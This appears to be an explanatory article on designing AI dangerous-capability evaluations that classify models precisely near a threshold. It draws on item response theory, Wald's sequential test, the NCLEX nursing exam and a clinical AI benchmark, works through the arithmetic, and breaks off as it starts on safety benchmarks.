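# Designing AI capability evaluations that measure precisely near a dangerous-capability threshold

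## How a test measures precisely at one point on a scale

Capability evaluations test what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as troubleshoot a virology experiment or break into a computer network. Developers and governments use the results to decide which safeguards a system needs. Their policies often name a capability threshold, a level of real-world capability that calls for a different response, such as tighter security or a delayed release. A developer with a new model must then judge whether it is above or below the threshold. Ruling out the capability means concluding, with a stated confidence, that the model is below the threshold, while ruling it in means concluding that the model is above it.

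Most benchmarks, the standard published tests of AI, are designed to rank many models, so they include questions of every difficulty and report the average share of correct answers. That average may barely show whether a model has crossed a particular threshold. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and every model near the threshold gets the same 900 right and the same 60 wrong. Only the other 40 can distinguish a model just below the threshold from one just above it, so a model could cross the threshold while its average rises by only a percentage point or two.

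Licensing exams for people raise the same difficulty, because only the pass mark matters there. Psychometrics, the statistical study of tests, deals with it through item response theory (IRT), a family of models that link the chance of passing an item (one separately scored question or task) to the item's properties and the test-taker's ability. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, worked out how to choose items so that a test separates people best at one chosen level of ability. Allan Birnbaum's first report on the subject, in 1957, was about designing tests for decisions. His *Some Latent Trait Models* (Birnbaum, 1968) set out the logistic version of the theory that most testers now use. The methods carry over to AI with little change, according to *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025). A benchmark produces a table of passes and fails just as an exam does, with models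 in the rows instead of examinees.

### The threshold and the cut score

A capability threshold is a level of real-world capability, such as the point at which a model would give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. No test measures this directly. Evaluators use the model's passes and fails on test items to estimate its ability, written θ, which is its position on the scale that the items measure. They must also choose a cut score, the point on that scale that represents the capability threshold.

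A model's score on a test can differ greatly from the danger the test is meant to track. WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security, covers hazardous knowledge, and the Stanford textbook chapter *Data* describes it as a proxy for the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model might know the answers and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. Placing the model on an ability scale doesn't show how dangerous it is, because the scale's numbers are partly a convention. Birnbaum points out that an analyst can stretch or compress the scale freely, as long as the order of test-takers stays the same and the item curves change to match. An ability of 1.3 therefore doesn't correspond to any level of harm until someone ties it to evidence from outside the test, such as the scores of human experts.

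The decision can be wrong because the test puts the model on the wrong side of the cut score, or because the cut score does not match the dangerous-capability threshold. IRT helps only with the first kind of error, so even a very precise test can lead to the wrong decision if the cut score is misplaced.

Birnbaum allows the line to be somewhat vague. He takes two abilities, the highest that counts as definitely low and the lowest that counts as definitely high, and treats neither classification as an error for anyone in between. In his illustration, a rule wrongly passes 3% of test-takers at the lower ability and wrongly fails 8% at the upper. Moving the pass mark reduces one rate and increases the other. To reduce both, the tester needs a better scoring formula or a better test. The two errors have very different consequences for an AI developer, since a false rule-out leaves a dangerous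 model without its safeguards and a false rule-in burdens a harmless model with safeguards it doesn't need.

### Information from one item

The two-parameter logistic model gives the chance P that a test-taker of ability θ passes an item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises with ability near that point. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and analysts usually choose its unit so that abilities in some reference group have a standard deviation of 1. (Birnbaum's version has an extra constant of 1.7 in the exponent, which brings the curve within 0.01 of the one that Lord used, based on the normal distribution. The a in the formula above absorbs that constant.)

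Item information measures how much one result contributes to knowledge of θ. Code a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The result then has mean P and variance P(1 − P). Differentiating the formula gives the slope of the curve, which is aP(1 − P). If ability rises by a small amount δ, the expected result rises by aP(1 − P)δ, and that change has to show up against random variation with a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)). Dividing the slope by this standard deviation gives a signal-to-noise ratio per unit of ability. Its square is the item information:

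I(θ) = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

Birnbaum defines the information of any scoring formula as the squared slope of the expected score divided by the score's variance. For a single item, this equals the Fisher information. The log probability of the item's result u has slope a(u − P) with respect to θ, and the variance of that slope is a²P(1 − P), the same value that Birnbaum's definition gives.

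The product P(1 − P) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when P is one half. An item is therefore most informative about a test-taker who has an even chance of passing it, and a test with a single cut score needs items that a system exactly at the cut would pass half the time. Lord derived this in 1952 for items of equal discrimination and without guessing. He showed that difficulty should depend on the cut and not on the group taking the test, contrary to common advice of the time that if 30% of applicants are to pass, each item should be one that about 30% of them can answer. To award a single scholarship among 100 candidates, he would use items that the two best candidates answer correctly about half the time, whatever the other 98 can do. For the same reason, the share of current AI models that pass an item doesn't show whether the item belongs in a threshold test.

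### From items to a whole test

If item results are independent given ability, the test's information is the sum of the information from each item. The standard error of the ability estimate is about one over the square root of that sum.

If every item has a discrimination of 1.5 and the system is exactly at the cut, an item whose difficulty is also at the cut gives information of 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.5625. The system has a 0.953 chance of passing an item two units easier, so that item gives 2.25 × 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.10. An item two units harder gives the same amount. Forty items at the cut have a test information of 22.5 and a standard error of about 0.21, while forty items two units away have a test information of about 4.1 and a standard error of about 0.50. A tester using only items two units away would need about 220 of them, roughly 5.5 times as many, to match the precision of the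 forty at the cut.

Suppose the developer uses the forty items at the cut and rules out the capability if the model passes 14 or fewer. A model exactly at the cut would score that low 4% of the time. A model half a unit below the cut has a 32% chance of passing each item, and the rule correctly clears it 72% of the time. With forty items two units too easy, a limit of 35 passes carries the same 4% risk of clearing a model at the cut, but it clears the weaker model only 33% of the time. Forty items two units too hard are worse, because a model exactly at the cut has a 14% chance of failing them all, so even a score of zero cannot rule out the capability with 95% confidence. The test would need 62 such items for a score of zero to be enough.

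It is also a mistake to judge precision by how steady the score is. In Lord's example, very weak test-takers average 0.3 correct answers with little variation, and somewhat abler ones average 0.31, so the test barely distinguishes the two groups. The standard error in score units is usually smallest where a test discriminates least. A model that gets 1% on every run of a very hard benchmark has a small error bar in percentage points, but its ability could still lie anywhere in a wide range.

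Spreading the difficulties also reduces precision at the cut. According to *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test* (Lord, 1952), if items discriminate equally, a test of varied difficulty discriminates less well near any single ability than one whose items all suit that ability. For forty items of discrimination 1.5, spacing the difficulties evenly from two units below the cut to two units above it lowers the test information at the cut from 22.5 to roughly 13.5, which gives a standard error of 0.27.

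How much precision a tester gives up elsewhere by concentrating items at the cut depends on the items' discrimination. The items of Lord's day correlated weakly with one another, and he found strong indications that a concentrated test would measure nearly everyone in the group better than a spread one, out to about two and a half standard deviations from the mean. Items with higher discrimination have taller, narrower information peaks. Doubling an item's discrimination from 1.5 to 3 quadruples its information at its own difficulty, to 2.25, but reduces it from 0.10 to 0.02 two units away. A designer who is unsure where the cut will lie therefore has reason to spread the items somewhat and accept a lower peak.

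All these figures are for a test of fixed length. Some exams instead stop as soon as a candidate's result is clear, so candidates near the pass mark answer more items than those far from it.

### What guessing costs

Many AI safety benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a model that knows nothing still gets some of the answers right. Birnbaum handles this with a third item property, c, the chance of passing that remains at very low ability:

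P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The formula fits the assumption that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses, and that a guess succeeds with probability c. Birnbaum adds that the curve may describe real results well even if this assumption is false. The difficulty b is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of knowing the answer. With four equally tempting options, c is 0.25, so a test-taker at that ability has a 62.5% chance of passing.

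Guessing lowers the information, which is still the squared slope divided by the variance. At θ = b, the slope drops from 0.25a to 0.1875a because guessing removes a quarter of the curve's rise. The variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234, so the information is (0.1875a)² / 0.234 = 0.15a², compared with 0.25a² without guessing. The forty items in the worked example now give a standard error of 0.27, and reducing it to the earlier 0.21 takes 67 items. Using ten answer options instead of four would raise the information to about 0.20a². Free-response questions and tasks that a model must carry out avoid most of the loss.

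The damage is very uneven for items away from the cut score. The table shows this for items with a discrimination of 1.5 and a system exactly at the cut score, and its last column is relevant to scoring.

| Item's difficulty | Information, no guessing | Information, c = 0.25 | Best weight with guessing, as a share of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units below the cut | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.99 |
| At the cut | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
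| Two units above the cut | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.17 |

Guessing reduces the information from the easy item by about a quarter and from the hard item by about seven eighths. Most passes on the hard item are lucky guesses, which are hard to tell apart from the few passes that come from knowledge. Without guessing, an item that is too hard is as useful at the cut as one that is too easy by the same amount, but with guessing the hard item is nearly worthless. The ideal multiple-choice item is about 0.2 units easier than the cut at this discrimination, though it gives only about 3% more information than an item exactly at the cut.

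Benchmark makers tend to respond to stronger models by writing harder multiple-choice questions, which can help rank the best systems. If the capability threshold lies well below the difficulty of those questions, they add very little to the decision about whether a model has crossed it.

### Weights for the items

Even with well-chosen items, a scoring rule can waste some of the information they provide. The usual rule counts correct answers, but under the two-parameter model the best rule weights each passed item by its discrimination, a. The slope of the log-likelihood, summed over the test, is Σa(u − P), so the results u enter only through the total Σau. Birnbaum shows that this total carries all the information about ability in the full pattern of passes and fails. The weights don't depend on difficulty, so passing a hard item earns no extra credit for its difficulty. The analyst uses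 the difficulties afterwards, when converting the total into an estimate of θ.

Birnbaum gives a deliberately extreme example in which two items have a discrimination of 100 and two have a discrimination of 1. The two high-discrimination items determine the main ranking of test-takers, and the other two only break ties.

Weighting the items also helps in a less extreme case. For any set of weights w, the information in the weighted score is (Σw × slope)² / Σw²P(1 − P). Suppose all forty items have their difficulty at the cut, twenty with a discrimination of 2 and twenty with a discrimination of 0.5. The best weights give a test information of 21.25, while counting correct answers gives 15.6, a loss of about a quarter. Counting correct answers on only the twenty high-discrimination items gives 20. A tester who uses an unweighted count would therefore do better to drop the low-discrimination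 items, because each adds as much variance to the total as a high-discrimination item but only a quarter of the slope.

If all items discriminate equally, as the Rasch model assumes, the count of correct answers loses no information about ability. Truong and Koyejo conclude that evaluators should check whether the Rasch model fits before trusting a total benchmark score. Evidence from the 1960s already suggested that items on human exams don't discriminate equally. In Birnbaum's figures for five language tests, from a sample of 3,805 people, the correlation between passing an item and the total score varied across items at least five times as much as sampling error could explain. The middle 90% of the correlations ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67.

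Guessing makes the best weights depend on ability. Each item's weight becomes the slope of its curve divided by P(1 − P), which equals its discrimination multiplied by K/P, where K is the chance that the test-taker knows the answer and P is the chance of a pass. In the know-or-guess model, K/P is the probability that a pass came from knowledge. For a system at the cut, this probability is 0.99 for the easy item in the table and 0.17 for the hard one, so a pass on the hard item should count about a sixth as much as a pass on the easy one.

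No single set of item weights is then best for all test-takers, which is a problem for a general exam. A threshold test avoids this because only one point on the scale matters, so the designer can use the weights that are best at that point. *An Analysis of the Verbal Scholastic Aptitude Test* (Lord, 1967) applied Birnbaum's model with guessing to that admissions test and examined both its information at different levels of ability and the best weights for its items. The weights depend on estimated discriminations, and with few test-takers the errors in those estimates can cancel the gain from weighting.

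### When partial credit helps

Long tasks often have stages that a marker can score separately. A model attacking a simulated network might find the weakness, gain access and then fail to extract the data. Pass-or-fail scoring gives that attempt the same score as one that never started. *Data* notes that graded results carry more information than binary ones, and gives the example of Terminal-Bench, a set of system administration tasks with scores from 0 to 100. How much more information they carry depends on where the stages lie relative to the cut.

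The graded response model, an extension of IRT to ordered scores, shows when partial credit improves precision at the cut. Under this model, a task with a discrimination of 1.5 and a final stage two units harder than the cut provides information of 0.10 at the cut when scored pass or fail. Adding credit for an intermediate stage whose difficulty lies at the cut raises the information to 0.59, nearly six times as much. If instead the full task lies at the cut and the intermediate stage is two units easier, partial credit raises the information only from 0.56 to 0.59, which hardly justifies the extra marking. Partial credit is therefore useful when a system at the cut is very unlikely to complete the full task but has about an even chance of completing an earlier stage. That stage must also be part of the capability being measured. Credit for tidy notes or a plausible plan may add points without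 providing any information about the dangerous capability.

Repeated attempts also produce fractional scores. *Data* mentions CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, which reports a pass rate over ten samples per problem. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in a single run. But ten attempts at one problem are less informative than one attempt at each of ten problems, because a model may always pass or always fail a given problem for reasons peculiar to that problem, in which case nine of the ten attempts add nothing.

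### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

Adding up item information requires what Birnbaum calls local independence: among test-takers of the same ability, passing one item does not change the chance of passing another. AI tests can easily break this condition. Several questions may draw on the same article, or several tasks may run in the same software environment, so one missing tool makes them all fail. Suppose the forty items at the cut come in eight groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3 among test-takers of the same ability. The variance of the total is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as it would be if the items were independent. The true standard error is about 0.31 instead of 0.21, and the forty items provide about as much information as eighteen independent ones.

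The statistical models used here also assume a single dimension, meaning that one number describes everything about a test-taker that affects its results. Truong and Koyejo find this doubtful for many AI benchmarks, which often mix items that draw on different capabilities. Two AI models with the same average may then have different strengths, one in reasoning and the other in factual recall. If causing harm takes both knowledge and practical troubleshooting, a model with much of the first and little of the second can get the same θ as a balanced model that poses a greater risk. In that case, separate scales, each with its own cut score, are safer, though they require more items.

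The shape of the curves is also an assumption, and data can refute it. Birnbaum explains that any rising curve is acceptable for a single item, since it merely defines the scale. Once the scale is fixed, data can test the curve of every further item. Lord tested his version on short tests made from 28 items, with 136 test-takers, and the predicted score distributions agreed well with the observed ones. That result concerns people taking written tests, and each AI test needs its own check. When a model acts over many steps in a task, its early actions can change how hard the rest of the task is, according to *Data*, in which case the item no longer has one fixed difficulty.

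An AI test-taker is also less well defined than a human one. In tests of autonomous work, the estimated ability is that of a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts. Better elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance, can raise the same model's estimated ability. A standard error of 0.21 accounts for chance variation from the test items but not for any ability that the testers failed to elicit.

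## Pass-or-fail testing: the nursing licence exam

Nursing graduates in the United States take the National Council Licensure Examination (NCLEX) to get a licence. They receive only a pass or a fail, not a score, and psychometricians call this kind of exam a classification test. About 328,000 people took the version for registered nurses in 2025. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which owns the exam, has run it as an adaptive test since 1994. A computer picks each question based on the answers so far and stops once the result is clear. An evaluator deciding whether an AI model is above or below a threshold faces a similar problem, usually with far fewer questions available.

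### How the exam reaches a decision

The cut score for registered nurses is 0.00 logits, according to NCSBN's *2025 NCLEX Examination Statistics* (2026). A logit is a unit of log odds. The exam uses the Rasch model, in which every item has a discrimination of 1, so a candidate's log odds of answering correctly equal their ability minus the item's difficulty.

The scale's zero point is arbitrary. NCSBN's board connects the scale to safe practice by reviewing the passing standard every three years, using a panel of expert judges, a survey of employers and educators, and past results. The standard was −0.42 until April 1998 and rose in five steps to 0.00 in 2013. The board has kept it there since, most recently after a review in April 2026. A candidate exactly at the standard now has a 50% chance of answering an item of difficulty zero correctly, up from 40% before the rise. Practical nurses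 take a separate exam with a standard of −0.18, which is not comparable because the two exams draw on different item pools.

Each candidate answers between 85 and 150 items. After every answer, the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability and chooses the next item by three criteria, according to Pearson's *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026). The item must come from the content area that brings the exam closest to its planned mix, the candidate should have about a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a repeat candidate must not have seen it in an earlier sitting. The exam therefore matches its items to the candidate, even though its purpose is to make a decision at the standard, and a strong candidate spends most of it on items well above the standard.

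Once the candidate has answered the minimum number of items, the computer stops as soon as it is 95% certain which side of the standard the candidate is on. Fifteen of the 85 items in the shortest exam are new ones on trial, which don't count. The 70 scored items, if each gives the Rasch model's maximum information of 0.25, have a standard error of about 0.24 logits, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.47 either side of the estimate. A candidate whose estimate is half a logit from the standard can therefore stop at the minimum. If the longest exam also has 15 trial items, its 135 scored items narrow the interval to about 0.34 either side. (These figures treat every item as pass-or-fail, while the real exam gives partial credit on some.)

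A candidate closer to the standard than that will usually get the maximum number of questions. The computer then drops the 95% requirement and passes anyone whose final estimate is at or above the standard. It uses the same rule for a candidate who runs out of time after answering the minimum number of questions, but automatically fails anyone who runs out of time before that.

The exam gets longer as more candidates come close to the standard. The table uses figures for registered nurses from Pearson's annual report, which NCSBN (2026) printed in the papers for its annual meeting.

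| Candidates | Passed | Stopped at the minimum | Reached the maximum | Average items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time, US-educated, 2024 | 91.2% | 65.4% | 16.7% | 99.8 |
| First-time, US-educated, 2025 | 86.7% | 59.1% | 20.5% | 102.8 |
| All candidates, 2025 | 69.1% | 54.8% | 23.1% | 105.3 |
| All candidates, October to December 2025 | 57.6% | 48.5% | 27.8% | 109.1 |

For first-time US-educated candidates, NCSBN estimates that 90% of decisions would be the same if everyone immediately retook the exam with different items. This consistency rate also limits the share of decisions that could be wrong. If two sittings are independent given the candidate's ability, and every candidate is at least as likely to get the right result as the wrong one, 10% disagreement means that between about 5% and 10% of decisions are wrong. The 95% rule doesn't limit errors to 5% overall, because it doesn't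 decide the result for a fifth of these candidates.

### Wald's sequential test

The main alternative to the confidence-interval rule, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT, 1947), comes from factory quality control. It was designed to decide between two possible proportions of good products, such as 50% and 80%, by checking one product at a time. *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing* (Eggen, 2008) traces the SPRT's use in deciding whether students have mastered a subject to 1969, and its use in adaptive tests to Mark Reckase's work in 1983.

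The tester picks two ability levels, one on each side of the cut. The range between them is the zone of indifference, which resembles the gap Birnbaum left between definitely low and definitely high abilities. Eggen says the zone can mean either that no test can guarantee the right decision so close to the cut, or that the examiner doesn't mind whether test-takers in that range pass or fail.

The tester also sets two acceptable error rates: α, the chance of concluding "above" about a test-taker at the lower level, and β, the chance of concluding "below" about one at the upper level. After each item, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far if the test-taker's ability equals the upper level, divided by their probability if it equals the lower level. Testing stops with the verdict "above" when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and with "below"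 when it falls to β/(1 − α).

With both error rates at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Logarithms are easier to work with because they turn the product over items into a sum, and the limits become +2.94 and −2.94. Suppose the items have a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty exactly at the cut, and the two levels are 0.5 above and 0.5 below it. A test-taker at the upper level passes such an item 67.9% of the time, and one at the lower level 32.1% of the time. A pass therefore adds ln(0.679/0.321) = 0.75 to the log ratio, and a failure subtracts 0.75. A lead of three passes gives 2.25, which is below the upper limit, and a lead of four gives 3.0, which is above it. The procedure therefore only requires counting passes and failures, and testing stops when either leads the other by four.

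The count behaves like a random walk between two barriers, so the average length and the chance of each verdict have exact formulas.

| Ability relative to the cut | Chance of the verdict "above" | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|
| At the cut | 50% | 16.0 |
| 0.25 above | 82% | 13.7 |
| 0.5 above (edge of the zone) | 95% | 10.1 |
| 1 above | 99.8% | 6.3 |

A fixed-length test that decided by majority would need 21 of the same items to keep the error at the edges of the zone to 5%. The sequential test uses fewer items on average at every ability level, though individual runs can be long. For a test-taker exactly at the cut, a quarter of runs go past 20 items and about one in twenty go past 40. Wald's procedure is certain to end eventually, but it has no maximum length, which Eggen considers absolutely necessary in educational testing.

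The width of the zone affects the test's length far more than the error rates do. Halving the zone, to 0.25 either side, halves the step per item to 0.375. The lead then has to reach eight, and the average for a test-taker at the cut rises from 16 items to 64. Guessing also lengthens the test. With four answer options, a failure still subtracts 0.75, but a pass adds only 0.44 because some passes are lucky guesses.

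The 5% error rate applies at the edges of the zone, but a system exactly at the cut gets the verdict "below" half the time. A zone centred on the cut therefore gives poor protection if the cut marks a dangerous capability. A developer who wants to rule the capability out can set the zone's upper level at the cut and its lower level somewhere below that.

The sequential test can be compared with the earlier forty-item test, which used items of the same discrimination and cleared a model at the cut 4% of the time and a model half a unit below it 72% of the time. For the comparison, the sequential test's levels are set at those two abilities, and its error rates at 4% for a false rule-out and 28% for failing to clear the weaker model. With item difficulty midway between the levels, each result moves the log ratio by 0.375. The test rules the capability out when failures lead passes by eight,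 and stops without ruling it out when passes lead failures by four. It clears a model at the cut 3.9% of the time and the weaker model 79% of the time, using an average of 19 items for the model at the cut and 29 for the weaker one. Both error rates are slightly lower than the fixed test's, with a quarter to a half fewer items on average.

### What simulations found about stopping rules

Eggen compared the SPRT with a confidence-interval rule in a simulation first published in 1999. The simulation used a real bank of 250 mathematics items for adult learners and 5,000 simulated test-takers, who each answered at most 25 items. The interval rule stopped the test once the interval around the ability estimate excluded the cut, and the interval's width was set to make the rule about as accurate as the SPRT. Both procedures chose items at the current ability estimate. The tests could be this short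 because the items' discrimination was high, averaging about 3.1. The table below shows the average number of items and the share of correct decisions.

| Error rates | SPRT, zone 0.11 either side | SPRT, 0.16 | SPRT, 0.21 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2 items, 95.8% | 15.4 items, 95.2% | 11.4 items, 95.2% | 15.4 items, 94.6% |
| 10% | 18.7 items, 95.6% | 12.5 items, 94.9% | 9.1 items, 93.9% | 13.0 items, 94.5% |

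With the widest zone and 5% error rates, the SPRT used about a quarter fewer items than the interval rule and was no less accurate. With the narrowest zone, it used 50% more items than the interval rule, and most of its runs must have ended at the 25-item limit. The SPRT is therefore shorter than the interval rule only if the tester accepts a fairly wide zone. The interval rule has no zone and is meant to place every test-taker above or below the cut itself, so it generally uses more items for people close to the cut.

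Lin and Spray (2000), in *Effects of Item-Selection Criteria on Classification Testing*, ran the SPRT on a pool of 360 items from the ACT, a US college admissions test. Each condition had 100,000 simulated test-takers, whose abilities had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a test could use the whole pool. With the cut at −0.32, error rates set at 5% and a zone extending 0.20 either side of the cut, tests used an average of 64.7 items and 94.5% of decisions were correct. Widening the zone to 0.28 either side reduced the average length to 37.7 items and the accuracy to 93.6%.

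The percentage of correct decisions depends heavily on how many test-takers are close to the cut, so it is a poor guide to the error rate for one who is. With the cut moved to 1.79, 99.1% of decisions were correct, from an average of 6.3 items. But fewer than 4% of the simulated test-takers were above that cut, so a rule that called everyone "below" without asking a question would have been right 96% of the time. Similarly, a dangerous-capability test that had correctly cleared fifty weak models would have an excellent record, but that record would not show how accurate the test is for a model near the threshold. An evaluator needs the error rates at stated distances from the cut, as in the random-walk table above.

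A test can also stop early when the remaining items probably can't change the verdict. Eggen describes work by Matthew Finkelman, who added a rule for this. In Finkelman's example with one cut score, the test with this rule used 20% fewer items at the same accuracy.

### Items at the cut or at the current estimate

Researchers have differed in where they aim the items. According to Thompson's 2007 guide to variable-length classification tests, Reckase (1983) and Kingsbury and Weiss (1983) aimed them at the current estimate of ability, Spray and Reckase (1994, 1996) aimed them at the cut score, and Eggen (1999) did both.

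The stopping rules in the table from Eggen were all compared using items aimed at the test-taker's current ability estimate. Lin and Spray's three selection methods all aimed at the cut or the two levels beside it. They needed 64.7, 64.7 and 65.7 items with the cut at −0.32, so a tester who aims near the cut can use the ordinary item information formula and lose almost nothing. Neither set of results directly compares aiming at the cut with aiming at the test-taker, but we can compare them with the same arithmetic as before. The example uses items with a discrimination of 1.5 and a test-taker one unit above the cut, and assumes that the ability estimate is already correct.

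| Stopping rule | Items at the cut | Items at the test-taker's ability |
|---|---|---|
| SPRT, zone 0.5 either side, 5% errors | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 95% confidence interval clears the cut | about 11 | about 7 |

(The figures for the interval rule come from the large-sample formula, which is rough for such short tests, but the ratio between them is sound.)

The interval rule works better with items at the current ability estimate. It stops when the interval around the estimate is narrow enough, and the interval's width depends on how much information the items provide at the test-taker's own ability. Items at the cut are too easy for this test-taker, so they narrow the interval slowly. The SPRT compares two fixed levels close to the cut, so it gains most from items whose pass rates differ most between those levels, whatever the test-taker's ability. In practice its advantage is larger than one item,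 because early ability estimates are poor and an item aimed at a bad estimate may be far from both the test-taker's ability and the cut.

The two methods select almost the same items for test-takers near the cut, so the choice between them matters least for the people who are hardest to classify. It also makes little difference to the NCLEX, because a candidate far enough from the standard for the choice to matter will finish at the 70-item minimum anyway. The choice has a bigger effect on the item bank, because NCLEX-style selection requires good items at every level of ability, while an SPRT with items at the cut requires them only around that point. This suits an evaluator who has to write each task by hand.

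AI policies often set several thresholds, each with its own safeguards. Eggen also simulated a test with two cuts, at −0.13 and 0.33, and 5% error rates. Choosing items at the cut nearest the test-taker's results so far took 16.8 items on average and gave about 90% correct decisions. Choosing items to separate the same two fixed points for everyone took 18.4 to 18.7 items and gave 88% to 89.5% correct decisions. An evaluator with two thresholds can therefore use a few items to find which threshold is in doubt, then choose the remaining items near it.

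### A pass line for AI models

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tests AI models on Australian clinical policy, such as which medicines the government subsidises and when a vaccine is due. Epstein wrote its 142 questions and put them to 28 models between July and October 2026. Unlike most benchmarks, it has a pass line. Before the first run, Epstein fixed a rule based on the leading model's 95% confidence interval. Models fail if the whole interval is below the line and pass if the whole interval is above it. If the interval crosses the line, the result is undecided and the benchmark needs more questions.

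The top-scoring model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of the 137 scored questions correctly (92.7%), with a confidence interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The interval included the 95% threshold, so the model neither passed nor failed. Epstein calculates that if the model kept scoring 92.7%, it would take about 350 questions to put the whole interval below the threshold. To pass on the existing questions, the model would have needed at least 136 correct answers, which would have put the whole interval above the threshold.

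The verdict also depended on a few answer keys. If two of the leader's correct answers had rested on wrong keys, its interval would have dropped to between 85.3% and 94.9%, and the verdict would have been "fail". Epstein found one wrong key, on the treatment of rheumatic fever. It came from a 2017 article that a newer guideline had replaced, and 19 of the 28 models had lost the mark for giving the current answer. Correcting the key raised the number of questions needed for a verdict from about 205 to about 350. Near a cut score, an evaluator may gain more from having a second expert check the keys than from writing another fifty questions.

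Epstein moved the line from 90% to 95% in September 2026, after seeing results, arguing that one error in ten is too many for rules that decide a subsidy or a vaccine. The verdict is undecided at either value. The rule also sets no maximum number of questions, and Epstein points out that rechecking the interval each time the set grows would inflate the error rate. An ordinary 95% interval is designed for a single check, so an evaluator who keeps adding questions until the interval clears the line is more likely to get a verdict by chance. The NCLEX limits this by not checking before 70 scored items and by stopping at 150 items in all. Wald's limits allow for a check after every item.

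An SPRT on the same answers can give different verdicts depending on the width of the zone. With levels of 92.5% and 97.5% correct and 5% error rates, each correct answer adds 0.053 to the log ratio and each wrong one subtracts 1.10. The leader's 127 correct and 10 wrong answers total −4.3, well below the limit of −2.94, so the verdict would be "below the line". With levels of 94% and 96%, the total is −1.4 and the verdict is undecided again. Both calculations are correct. The wide zone produces a decision because the test only compares whether the model looks more like a 92.5% model or a 97.5% one. A tester who picked the zone after seeing the score could get either verdict, so testers have to fix both the zone and the line in advance.

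The benchmark needs so many questions partly because its line is a high percentage. A model exactly at the line passes 95% of the questions, and for a question it has a 95% chance of passing, P(1 − P) is 0.0475, about a fifth of the maximum. Replacing easy questions with hard ones would give more information per question, but 95% of a harder set is a different standard. With item response theory, an evaluator who knows each question's difficulty can work out what ability corresponds to 95% on the full set, and then test mainly with questions that a model of that ability passes about half the time.

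### What changes when the test-taker is an AI model

A nurse who fails must wait at least 45 days before another attempt and then gets different items. A model can retake the same test within minutes, with no record of the last attempt unless the evaluator supplies one. Repeating the test is therefore an easy way to measure run-to-run variation, which Epstein's intervals leave out, but it doesn't replace new questions. In the one repeat Epstein ran, the two runs agreed on 276 of 284 results, so a second pass over the same questions would hardly have narrowed the uncertainty about the model's standing.

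When evaluators run many models or configurations and look at the best score, that score is more likely than the others to be high by luck, as Epstein notes of the highest of 28 noisy scores. This error favours passing a model that isn't good enough on a clinical test, but it makes a dangerous-capability test more cautious, because the strongest result looks a little more dangerous than it is.

Early stopping is more useful when each task takes longer. The average NCLEX item takes about 75 seconds, according to NCSBN's figures, and a model needs less time than that for a question like those in AusClinBench, so an evaluator can simply run all the questions. When a model works for hours on each software or laboratory problem, cutting a test from 21 tasks to 10 saves a lot of time. But a sequential test has to wait for each result before going on. For a model exactly at the cut, the worked example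 takes 16 tasks on average, or 128 hours if each task takes eight hours and they run one after another. Running the tasks four at a time, and checking the lead only after each batch, raises the average to 18.8 tasks but finishes in about 38 hours.

An AI developer can also report that a test did not rule the capability out, and apply the safeguards. A licensing board has no such option when a candidate reaches the maximum length of the NCLEX. It must pass or fail the candidate on the best estimate of their ability, even if that estimate is barely above the standard. The NCLEX is similarly cautious when a candidate runs out of time before answering the minimum number of questions, and fails them because there is too little evidence.

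All of these procedures take the items' difficulty and discrimination as known. In 2025 the NCLEX tried out 2,502 new items for registered nurses on an average of 905 candidates each before any could count towards a score, and statistical checks flagged 8.7% of them. Spray and Reckase, in *The Effect of Item Parameter Estimation Error on Decisions*, used simulations to study how errors in those values affect how often the SPRT is wrong and how long it runs. In the worked example, if the items' true discrimination is 1.0 and the tester believes it is 1.5, a lead of four is too small, and the error rate at the edges of the zone rises from about 5% to 12%. If the items are really 0.25 units harder than the tester believes, a system at the upper edge gets the verdict "below" 18% of the time. Few AI evaluators can try their items on close to 905 test-takers; Epstein, for example, had 28 models.

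## Calibrating and choosing questions for language models: safety benchmarks

Calibration means estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination from many test-takers' results. Evaluators need these estimates before they can choose items by how much information each provides. For AI tests, the test-takers are other models, and public leaderboards already hold results for thousands of them. Several groups have used such results to fit item response models to existing benchmarks and measured how far they could shorten the tests.

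The forerunner is Fluid Benchmarking, introduced in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025), which fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six general benchmarks. Like the NCLEX, the test matches each item to the current estimate of the test-taker's ability, but it stops after a fixed number of items. It was tried on successive snapshots of six models during training. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the scores fluctuated less between snapshots than with random selection and better predicted how the models would rank on a related benchmark, with fifty times fewer items. The fit also helped identify bad questions, as many of the items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys.

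### Six safety benchmarks

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to six safety benchmarks. Only one, WMDP-Bio (the biology part of WMDP), tests dangerous knowledge. AIR-Bench 2024, Anthropic Red Team, HarmBench and SimpleSafety contain harmful or adversarial requests, and a model does well by responding safely. SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions about safety. A model's results on these five show little about how much damage it could do if it complied with harmful requests.

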